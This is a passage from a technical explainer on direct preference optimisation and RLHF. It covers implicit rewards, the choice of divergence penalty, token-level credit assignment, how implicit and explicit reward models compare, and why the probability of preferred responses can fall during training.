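| Chi-squared plus KL | u log u + (u − 1)² | log u + 2u − 1 | −∞ | Yes |

The chi-squared penalty shows what goes wrong. Latham and Moharrami give its optimal policy as

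π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × max(0, 1 + (r(x, y) − τ)/(2β))

where τ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example at β = 1, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.475, 0.435 and 0.09, and the formula β f′(u) recovers both reward gaps correctly. At β = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.4375, 0.5625 and 0. The formula still puts B 1 point above A, but it puts A only 0.875 above C, when the true gap is 1. The policy would be the same if C's reward were −10, and so would the formula's answer. Rewards from different classes now share an optimal policy, so the correspondence is no longer one-to-one.

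Adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty fixes this, because log u goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists this combination among the penalties that meet the condition. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely, also works, because it is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that treats all responses as equally likely. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves both lemmas for the entropy bonus.

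The choice of penalty makes a practical difference. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a public dataset of dialogues. Reverse KL gave the highest accuracy on preferences, 67.2%, and the least varied responses. Forward KL gave the most varied responses, but its accuracy was only 54.3%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence came close to reverse KL on accuracy, at 66.8%, and beat it when GPT-4 judged answers to a separate set of questions.

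### The same policy under other settings

A policy's implicit reward depends on β and π_ref as well as on the policy. Computing it with a tenth of the β used in training makes every reward a tenth as large. The table below gives the implicit reward of the example's optimal policy, which has probabilities of 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053, under four settings.

| β | Reference probabilities of A, B, C | Implicit rewards of A, B, C | Predicted chance that B beats A |
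|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.33, 0.67, −1.33 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.03, 0.07, −0.13 | 52% |
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.08, 0.57, −1.84 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.18, −0.02, −0.64 | 45% |

Changing β changes only the predicted strength of each preference. Changing the reference can reverse a preference's direction, as in the last row, where the policy chooses B more often than A but less often than the reference did. A model published without its reference policy therefore has no definite implicit reward. If the reference is known but β is not, one can recover the order of the responses to each prompt and the relative sizes of the reward gaps between them, but not how often labellers would agree with that order.

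Implicit rewards also can't be compared across prompts. Suppose a second prompt has three responses that all deserve a reward of 5. The optimal policy for it is the reference policy, so all three have an implicit reward of 0. Response B to the first prompt has an implicit reward of 0.67 but a true reward of 2. Sorting these four responses by implicit reward would put B first, although its true reward is the lowest. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons has the same weakness, because the level of its rewards on each prompt is also arbitrary.

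Latham and Moharrami face this problem when they try to train a policy for one group of users while guaranteeing a minimum expected reward to another. They cannot tell from comparisons whether the policy meets the minimum, because adding any function of the prompt to the second group's reward changes the reward's level but not the group's choices. They therefore assume a reward scale with a fixed zero point. They note that one could instead require a minimum improvement over the reference policy, because the prompt terms cancel in the difference between the two policies' expected rewards, but this would be a different guarantee.

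### Recovering the reward behind the data

Theorem 1 shows that each class of rewards has a policy that represents it. Every policy with positive probabilities is also optimal for some reward. If the reward is the policy's own implicit reward, the partition function is 1, so the closed form for the optimum gives back the same policy. Neither fact implies that DPO recovers the reward behind the labellers' choices.

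Being optimal for some reward is a very weak property. Even a model trained on randomly assigned labels has it, as does one that almost always repeats a single word. Cao and colleagues prove a more general result for agents that act over several steps. Given any policy with positive probabilities and any function v that assigns a value to each state, they construct a reward for which the policy is optimal and v gives the expected future score. If future rewards don't count, their formula becomes v plus a constant times log π, which is the DPO formula with a uniform reference policy and v as the prompt term.

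Whether DPO recovers the actual reward depends on the data and training. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that at the global minimum of the DPO loss, the implicit reward equals the true utility plus a constant for each prompt. This holds only if labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy class contains the right policy, and the comparisons connect all of a prompt's responses to one another. If labellers in the example only ever compared A with B, their choices would fix the ratio of B's probability to A's at about 1.63 but would not determine C's probability. A policy that chose C 5% of the time and one that chose it 90% of the time could have the same loss.

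Recovering the reward function also depends on labellers making mistakes at a rate that varies with the reward gap between responses. Skalse and colleagues compare noisy choices with error-free ones. Labellers who always choose the higher-reward response pick B over A whether the gap is 1 or 10, so their choices reveal only the order. Bradley-Terry labellers make more mistakes when the gap is small, so its size can be inferred from their mistake rate. The researchers stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

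Kallus studies the case in which the form of the noise is unknown, so the probability of a preference is some unknown increasing function of the reward gap. That function absorbs β, and in general the data no longer identify the reward, so Kallus aims to recover the optimal policy instead. The method fixes how far the policy may move from the reference rather than fixing β, so multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change the optimal policy. It is enough to know the reward up to scale and a term that depends only on the prompt, and Kallus proves that sufficiently varied comparisons among three or more responses can determine the reward to that extent.

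### Whether an untrained model is a reward model

The subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to a model in DPO training, whose parameters define both a policy and a reward. At the start of training every log ratio is zero, so the implicit reward is the same for all responses and contains no information about preferences.

One can also compute the log ratio for a model trained in other ways. For example, the log ratio between an SFT model and the pretrained model it came from shows which responses fine-tuning made more likely. A model fine-tuned on recipes would have a high implicit reward for recipes. This score may be useful, but the theorem gives no reason to think it matches anyone's preferences.

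Other researchers make a stronger claim about models with no preference training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports their proof that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, which they call an endogenous reward. They treat each token as an action and interpret the scores behind the model's token probabilities as estimates of long-term reward. A standard reinforcement learning equation then converts these estimates into a reward for each token.

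The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. This may be roughly true of carefully chosen answers, but it describes web text poorly, since web text includes spam, mistakes and both sides of most arguments. A pretrained model that follows a question about France with a question about Germany is imitating its training data well. An endogenous reward taken from that model could give the second question a high score as a response to the first.

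## Rewards for single tokens and the trained model as a reward model

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one choice, with one probability and one reward, but a language model chooses each token separately. PPO trains the model on these individual choices, with a KL penalty on every token, although the reward arrives only with the last token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived DPO for single tokens. The loss is the same, but each token has its own implicit reward. If those rewards are accurate, a DPO-trained model could be used to identify which part of a response made it good or bad, and could replace a separate reward model.

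### Choosing one token at a time

In the token-level version, a state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action a is the next token. The next state s′ is always s with a appended. Each token can have a reward r(s, a), and the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards. If labellers judge only complete responses, one can put the whole reward on the last token.

The value V(s) is the most that a policy can expect to gain from state s onwards, counting future rewards minus future KL penalties. Q(s, a) is the same quantity once the next token is known to be a:

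Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V is zero when the response is complete. Choosing a token is now the same problem as choosing a whole response, with Q in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

At the start of a response, V is the familiar β log Z(x).

The earlier example with responses A, B and C also works token by token. Suppose A is "Yes probably", B is "Yes definitely" and C is "No", where each word is one token. The rewards are still 1, 2 and 0, given at the end of the response, and β is 1. Working backwards from the end gives a value of 1.50 for having written "Yes", and then a value of 1.33 for the empty response.

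| State | Next token | Reference probability | Q | V | Optimal probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 0.947 | 0.17 |
| Start | No | 0.2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.053 | −1.33 |
| After "Yes" | probably | 0.625 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.380 | −0.50 |
| After "Yes" | definitely | 0.375 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.620 | 0.50 |

The log ratios for "Yes" and "definitely" add up to 0.67, the implicit reward of B given earlier. "Yes" has a positive log ratio, although it received no reward itself, because it leads to the better responses.

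Taking logarithms of the formula for π* shows what the last column measures:

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage of the token, or how much better off the policy is for having written it.

### The starting value cancels

Substituting r(s, a) + V(s′) for Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − V(s′)

When we add up the token rewards over a response, the intermediate values cancel, because each appears once with a minus sign, as the value after one token, and once with a plus sign, as the value before the next. The value at the end is zero, so the total reward is the sum of the log ratios plus the value of the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that value, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The token log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole response, so the result is exactly the DPO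 loss.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that token-level reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. The reward can be computed from Q as Q(s, a) − V(s′), and Q from the reward by working backwards from complete responses, as in the table. Two different rewards can't lead to the same Q. Where they differ closest to the end of a response, all later values are the same under both, so the Q-functions must differ there. This argument applies only if the process never returns to an earlier state, which is true of text because every token makes it longer.

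Their version of Q also includes β log π_ref(a|s). The optimal policy is then a softmax of Q/β, just as a language model's token probabilities are a softmax of its raw scores (logits). The logits multiplied by β are therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function". As with the result for whole responses, being optimal for some reward is a very weak property.

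### Many token rewards, one policy

At the level of whole responses, two rewards are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends on the prompt. At the token level, the class is larger. One can choose any function Φ of the state that is zero for complete responses and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The added terms telescope too, so the total reward for each response changes only by −Φ of the prompt, and labellers' preferences stay the same. In the example, the rewards could be 1 for "Yes", 0 for "probably" and 1 for "definitely", instead of all being given at the end. The totals are still 1, 2 and 0, and every log ratio in the table is the same.

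Rafailov and colleagues showed that each of these larger classes contains a reward of the form β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), so DPO can represent any token-level reward up to shaping. Preferences between complete responses can't show which tokens originally received the reward, and they can show each token's advantage only if they determine the optimal policy.

Limited data often doesn't determine how much credit each token gets. Suppose labellers in the example compare only B with C, and the model fits their choices perfectly. The log ratios of "Yes" and "definitely" must then add up to 2 more than the log ratio of "No". The policy in the table meets this condition, but so does one that chooses "Yes" 96.7% of the time and keeps the reference's probabilities for the second token. Its log ratios are 0.19 for "Yes", 0 for "definitely" and −1.81 for "No". The two policies have the same loss, but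 only the first gives "definitely" any credit. Which policy training produces depends on the network and on what it learned from other prompts.

### Planted errors and beam search

Evidence that DPO learns sensible credit assignment first came from a few example summaries. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position". The implicit rewards dropped at the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere, even between the two errors. The appendix has two more posts, in which the model identified "busted knee" and "iPhone" as errors. The examples were hand-picked and had blatant errors, and the researchers called them qualitative and asked for larger studies.

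The credit may not be very stable either. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward during training. The ranking of tokens gradually approached the final one, but the overlap in the top 20% of tokens remained limited, so a token that ranks near the top halfway through training may not rank there at the end.

A second experiment tested a prediction about search. Some systems improve a model's output by exploring several continuations and keeping those with the highest sum of reward so far and estimated future value. If β log π_ref counts as part of the reward, this is equivalent, by the telescoping argument, to searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy. A DPO-trained model should therefore need no separate value function. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses at each step, should be enough.

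Rafailov and colleagues tried beam search on 256 held-out posts with models trained at three values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries that people had preferred. Five beams raised win rates by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became very long and win rates fell despite GPT-4's known bias towards length, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO behaved similarly but peaked earlier. Two beams helped a little, and more made the summaries longer and worse. The search therefore exploits something like a learned reward, including its errors.

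### Comparing implicit and explicit rewards

A separate reward model, which the literature calls explicit, can start from the same language model as DPO and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. It then differs from the DPO model only in computing the score with a small output layer on top of the network's internal representation of the response. One can compare the two models by counting how often each ranks the preferred response first on unseen pairs.

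DPO-trained models did well on *RewardBench* (2024), an early public test of reward models, except on a group of older preference datasets. On *RM-Bench* (2024), DPO models outperformed explicit reward models trained on the same four datasets. On both benchmarks, DPO models did much worse when scored without the reference policy, using only the probability of each response. Their accuracy on *RM-Bench* was then between 44.6% and 54.4%, compared with 52.2% to 60.1% for the explicit models.

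Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit rewards more systematically in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds on one of three preference datasets, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on that dataset and five others. On test pairs from the training dataset, the two did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at worst.

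Even a 3% gap matters when a reward is used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model after DPO, sampled new responses from it, labelled them with either the explicit or the implicit reward, and trained it again. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after the first round of DPO. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with explicit labels and 11.1% with implicit ones.

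Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, distinguished two kinds of change in the test data. Either the responses keep their meaning or subject but use different words, or the subject changes. The accuracies below are averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
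| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Another maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward does much worse than an explicit reward model when the wording changes, but better when chat-trained models judge maths and code. This pattern may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies, since Lin and colleagues tested on chat, question answering and summaries, while *RewardBench* includes a lot of reasoning and code. The pattern doesn't explain why the implicit reward does better on a new subject, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

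### Why wording matters so much

To explain the rest of the gap, they first consider how one training step changes the reward of a response outside the training data. For an explicit reward model whose internal representations are held fixed, the reward rises if the new response's representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the dispreferred one's. These representations largely encode meaning, so the reward of a paraphrase of a good answer rises too.

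For the implicit reward, the effect also depends on which tokens the responses contain. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so making "Certainly" more likely at the start of an answer takes probability from other tokens. "Absolutely" can become less likely because it fits in the same place. A training step can therefore lower the reward of a response that means the same as the preferred one.

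Razin and colleagues proved that, in the simplified case where all responses are one token long and the representations are fixed, an implicit reward model ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however long it trains. The loss depends only on the difference between the logits of the two tokens in a pair, so training never changes the logits of other tokens, and their log ratios all change by the same amount. An explicit reward model can still rank unseen tokens correctly if their representations are well organised.

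Real training updates the whole network, so they also ran a direct test. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, and then paraphrased the responses. Both kinds of model were perfect on the original wording, and the explicit models were still perfect on the paraphrases. The implicit models were right about 2% of the time on the paraphrases, far worse than guessing, because training to prefer agreement had taught them to score reworded disagreement higher.

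Other researchers had suggested a different cause: an implicit reward model must learn to write good responses, which is often harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues argue against this. To score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, the policy need only make correct responses more probable by a factor of up to exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000, so a correct response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can remain extremely unlikely. They tested this on a puzzle in which the model must find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it failed to generate a single valid route.

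None of this contradicts the one-to-one correspondence, which concerns only which rewards a log ratio can represent. It does not guarantee that two representations of the same rewards will generalise in the same way from the same few thousand pairs.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in RLHF, because the outcome also depends on the training setup. Newer comparisons often leave out implicit rewards. For example, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) compares explicit reward models with language models that write out a judgement. It found that the explicit models were better overall but much worse on maths, where they scored around 70% and the language models scored over 90%.

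### Scoring the steps of a solution

Implicit token rewards have attracted the most interest in mathematical reasoning. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, while a process reward model scores each step, which helps to show where a solution went wrong. Process models are expensive because someone has to label the steps. One common method avoids human labelling by completing the solution many times from each step and counting how often the answer is right.

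Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, pointed out that a log ratio trained on whole solutions already contains a score for every partial one. If r(y) is the implicit reward of a complete solution, the log ratio of its first t tokens satisfies

β log(π(y₁…y_t|x)/π_ref(y₁…y_t|x)) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the average is over the reference policy's ways of finishing the solution. The result lies between the average reward of those completions, which it approaches when β is large, and the best reward among them, which it approaches when β is small. The difference between two successive values scores the step in between.

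This holds for any two language models with matching vocabularies, trained or not, because averaging π/π_ref over all the reference model's completions always gives the ratio for the partial text. The step scores therefore always agree with the model's own scores for complete solutions. Their mathematical accuracy depends on how accurate those complete scores are, including on solutions outside the training data.

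These rewards worked quite well in practice. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight sampled solutions to each of 33,000 problems, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. They then used the trained model to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions by three other models, judging each solution by its worst step. The version trained with DPO reached an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for a process model trained by the brute-force method. A version trained to classify single solutions as right or wrong reached 48.4% and used about 1/39 as much computation as the brute-force method.

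In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the test problems before DPO and 25.8% after. This made it the worst at writing solutions, although it was the best at scoring those of other models. A likely reason is that the reward was accurate on solutions like those in the training data, but the policy had drifted towards text on which nobody had checked the reward's accuracy.

PRIME avoids that problem by using two models. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui and colleagues (2025) train one model as an implicit process reward and another as the policy. They keep updating the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, using only right-or-wrong labels. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the policy's update combines the token rewards with the outcome of the whole solution. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME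 improved on the supervised model by 15.1% on average. It also beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version on seven reasoning benchmarks with a tenth of the training data.

That comparison does not show how much the token rewards contributed, since reinforcement learning on outcomes alone also improves a supervised model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, compared PRIME with outcome-only reinforcement learning on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. PRIME scored higher on the two Qwen models (15.2% against 14.5%, and 34.4% against 33.5%) and lower on the two Llama models (3.9% against 4.2%, and 9.2% against 9.8%).

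They blame the ambiguity shown in the "Yes definitely" example. Training constrains only the total reward for a complete solution, so many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit equally well. Their remedy keeps the log ratio but trains it at every point in the solution to predict whether the final answer will be right. The table shows average scores out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the wrong step in a solution.

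| Base model | DPO | Log ratio trained on outcomes | Log ratio trained at every token | Explicit token-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

The methods were much closer at choosing among complete solutions, and on Qwen3-8B the three log ratios were within 0.1 points of one another. This fits the diagnosis, because choosing a complete solution uses only the total reward. The test solutions on ProcessBench also had a different format from the training ones, so some of the gap may come from the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues also tested the endogenous reward, which needs no preference training. It was the worst of the five methods at choosing complete solutions on all four models.

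Another option is to assign rewards to whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) does this, and describes token-level implicit rewards as noisy and poor at generalising.

### When the environment is random

The telescoping sum relies on each token leading to a known next state. This fails for agents, which are language models that call tools, browse websites or talk to customers, because the next state then includes a reply that the model didn't write. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward now contains the expected value of the next state rather than its actual value, so the intermediate values no longer cancel and the log ratios don't add up to the total reward. However, each log ratio still equals the advantage of its token. If an agent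 sends a sensible request to a server that happens to be down, the failure lowers the total reward but not the advantage of the request.

Oh and colleagues computed these advantages from public pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, with no further training. They then used the advantages to choose one of eight attempts at tasks such as online shopping and airline customer service. Average success rose from 33.1% for a random attempt to 38.8% with a Gemma model, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with a Qwen model. Always choosing the best attempt would have given 45.4% and 67.5%. Of three trained reward models, two did about as well as random choice and one did worse.

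The advantages also predicted which attempts would fail, though less consistently. On airline tasks they were better predictors than a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for three of the four models tested, but on retail tasks the judge was much better for three of the four. The theory assumes that the public models are close to optimal for whatever reward their developers used, and the researchers concede that outsiders can hardly check this.

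How well the log ratio identifies successful attempts also depends on the reference model. The researchers trained a small model on the puzzle game Sokoban. When they used its true starting point as the reference, selecting by the log ratio gave a successful attempt for all 64 test puzzles. When they used a related base model instead, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points.

### Steering a large model with two small ones

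A log ratio can also change what another model writes. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* takes a small model before and after fine-tuning and applies the difference to a large model that has had no such training. At each token, the large model's probabilities are multiplied by the small pair's ratio and rescaled:

π(a|s) ∝ π_large(a|s) × π_tuned(a|s)/π_untuned(a|s)

Suppose the large model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and tuning raised the small model's probability for the first token from 40% to 60%. The ratios of the small model's tuned to untuned probabilities are 1.5 for the first token and 0.67 for the second. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and renormalising gives the first token a probability of 69%.

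Rafailov and colleagues noted that this is the formula for the optimal policy, with the large model as the reference and the small pair's advantage in place of Q − V. It is only approximate because the small pair's advantages describe how well the small reference model would continue from each token, and the large model would continue differently.

The approximation is good enough to be useful. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), a pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models steered larger Llama 2 models, which then outperformed the small tuned model in every test but one, where the difference was 0.1%. The method needs the large model's token probabilities but not its parameters, and all three models must share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that requirement by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. This let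 a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steer Llama-3.1-8B, and the combination consistently beat both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned one.

Log ratios become unreliable for very improbable tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the other 10⁻¹², the log ratio is about 9, although neither model is likely to ever write the token. When *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treated the log ratio of two base models, Llama and Gemma, as an implicit reward, the extreme scores went to junk tokens. Multiplying each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities solved the problem. The weighted scores then matched a difference between reward models built on the two families in how strongly they favour words about agency or about communion with others.

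## What training changes in the model

The correspondence between rewards and policies describes the policy that DPO training should reach. Training changes a real model through many small updates to shared parameters, and the model may not reach that policy. Developers who tracked these changes noticed that the probability of preferred responses often falls during training, even while the loss keeps improving.

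### The gradient

Training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the negative of the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues worked out the gradient of the DPO loss:

gradient = −β E[ w × (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)) ]

w = σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) )

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, E averages over preference pairs, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. In a training step, the first ∇ term makes the preferred response more probable and the second makes the dispreferred one less probable. The weight w sets how much each pair contributes to the step.

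The weight is the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that a labeller would have made the opposite choice. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. If the implicit reward puts the dispreferred response 2 points ahead, the weight is 0.88, and if it puts the preferred response 3 points ahead, the weight is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward gets wrong.

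The weight also determines where training stops when labellers disagree. Suppose a fraction p of them choose y over y′, and the model predicts a fraction q. Labels for y widen the gap with weight 1 − q, and labels for y′ narrow it with weight q. The net weight is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q, which is zero when the prediction matches the labels.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones. If people prefer one response to another with probability p, the average net push towards it is 2p − 1, however large the gap between the two log-probabilities becomes. Since a log-probability has no lower limit, training can keep lowering that of dispreferred responses indefinitely. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word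 "when" dozens of times in a row. The researchers kept this method in their test on film-review sentiment but dropped it from the summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output there was mostly meaningless.

### Change relative to the reference

The weight depends on log ratios, so it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference rather than which response is now more probable. Suppose a prompt has two responses with a reward gap of 1, and the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by e, from 0.11 to 0.30, which raises its probability only to about 0.23.

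The table compares four policies for this prompt. The DPO loss is averaged over many labellers, 73% of whom prefer the better response, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 1.

| Probability of the better response | Average DPO loss | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the reference) | 0.693 | 0.10 |
| 0.23 | 0.582 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.696 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | 1.194 | −0.86 |

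The loss is lowest and the objective highest when the policy gives the better response a probability of 0.23. A policy that gave the two responses equal chances would be slightly worse than the reference by both measures. The large penalty causes this. With a smaller penalty, β = 0.1, the optimal policy would choose the better response 99.96% of the time.

### Ranking accuracy

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often preference-trained models give the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. Implicit reward accuracy compares log ratios instead of probabilities, so the two measures can differ. In the example above, the optimal policy doesn't give the preferred response the higher probability, even though its implicit reward orders the two responses correctly.

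Most of the models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. To find out how high it could be, they derived the ratio of probabilities under the exact optimum:

π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

where α is the fraction of people who prefer y_w. The table gives their results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and responses. Because longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, the researchers also computed a version that adjusts for length. The ideal figures are medians over a range of values of β.

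| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps of 19 to 59 percentage points probably overstate how far training falls short. The ideal figures are for a model that fits these pairs perfectly, but the public models may never have been trained on them. Treating pairs on which every rater agreed as almost certain preferences also raises the ideal figures.

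In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, then checked how the models ranked the training pairs. When Pythia's loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the gap between the two responses widened in pairs that were already in the right order.

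Suppose the reference model ranks a pair of responses wrongly, giving the dispreferred response a log-probability that is higher than the preferred one's by c. After training, the model ranks the pair correctly only if its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With c = 50 and β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall from 0.69 to below 0.007. By the formula for the optimum, even a perfectly trained model would rank the preferred response first only if more than 99.3% of people preferred it.

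A low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Whole-response probabilities depend heavily on length and wording, and a model may produce neither response in a pair. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their runs with Pythia, it rose together with the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, while the model's parameters were still close to their starting values. As the parameters moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. The two measures stayed correlated for longer when the researchers gave the reference model more influence in the loss.

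### Whether DPO and RLHF have different optima

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same formula. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy makes the preferred response in every pair the more probable one. This requires

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β

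for all pairs. When the condition fails, they say, RLHF settles on its stated optimum while DPO keeps widening the gap relative to the reference.

In the two-response example, the left-hand side of the condition is log(1/9), or −2.2, and the right-hand side is −1, so the condition fails. Yet the table shows that the DPO loss and the RLHF objective have the same best policy, at 0.23. When policies are unrestricted and labels follow Bradley-Terry, the two share an optimum whichever response the reference policy makes more likely.

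The problem lies in how the proof treats labels. To show that the RLHF optimum doesn't minimise the DPO loss, Yang and colleagues raise the odds of the preferred response slightly and find that the loss falls. This is true if everyone prefers that response. If 27% of labellers choose the other one, raising the odds also increases the loss on their labels, and at a gap of 1 the two effects cancel. This step in the proof also never uses the failed condition, so the same argument would show that the optima differ when the reference gives each response a probability of one half, although under the theorem they agree in that case. Later in the same appendix, a formula gives DPO's optimal log odds as the reference log odds plus the reward gap divided by β, which is also the RLHF answer.

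With only one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses widens. The same is true of the loss for a separate reward model, whose rewards RLHF would then use to train its policy. Both methods therefore share this problem of limited data, although they may respond to it differently in practice.

The paper's measurements are still useful because they show how often the reference model outweighs the labels. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a common dataset. The difference between the two responses' reference log-probabilities had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward gap divided by β averaged just 0.2. That implies an average reward gap of 0.02, at which labellers would be almost evenly split, so the scale of the rewards is probably too small. But even if the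 gap were 1 for every pair, the condition would fail for roughly 37% of them, assuming the log-probability differences are normally distributed.

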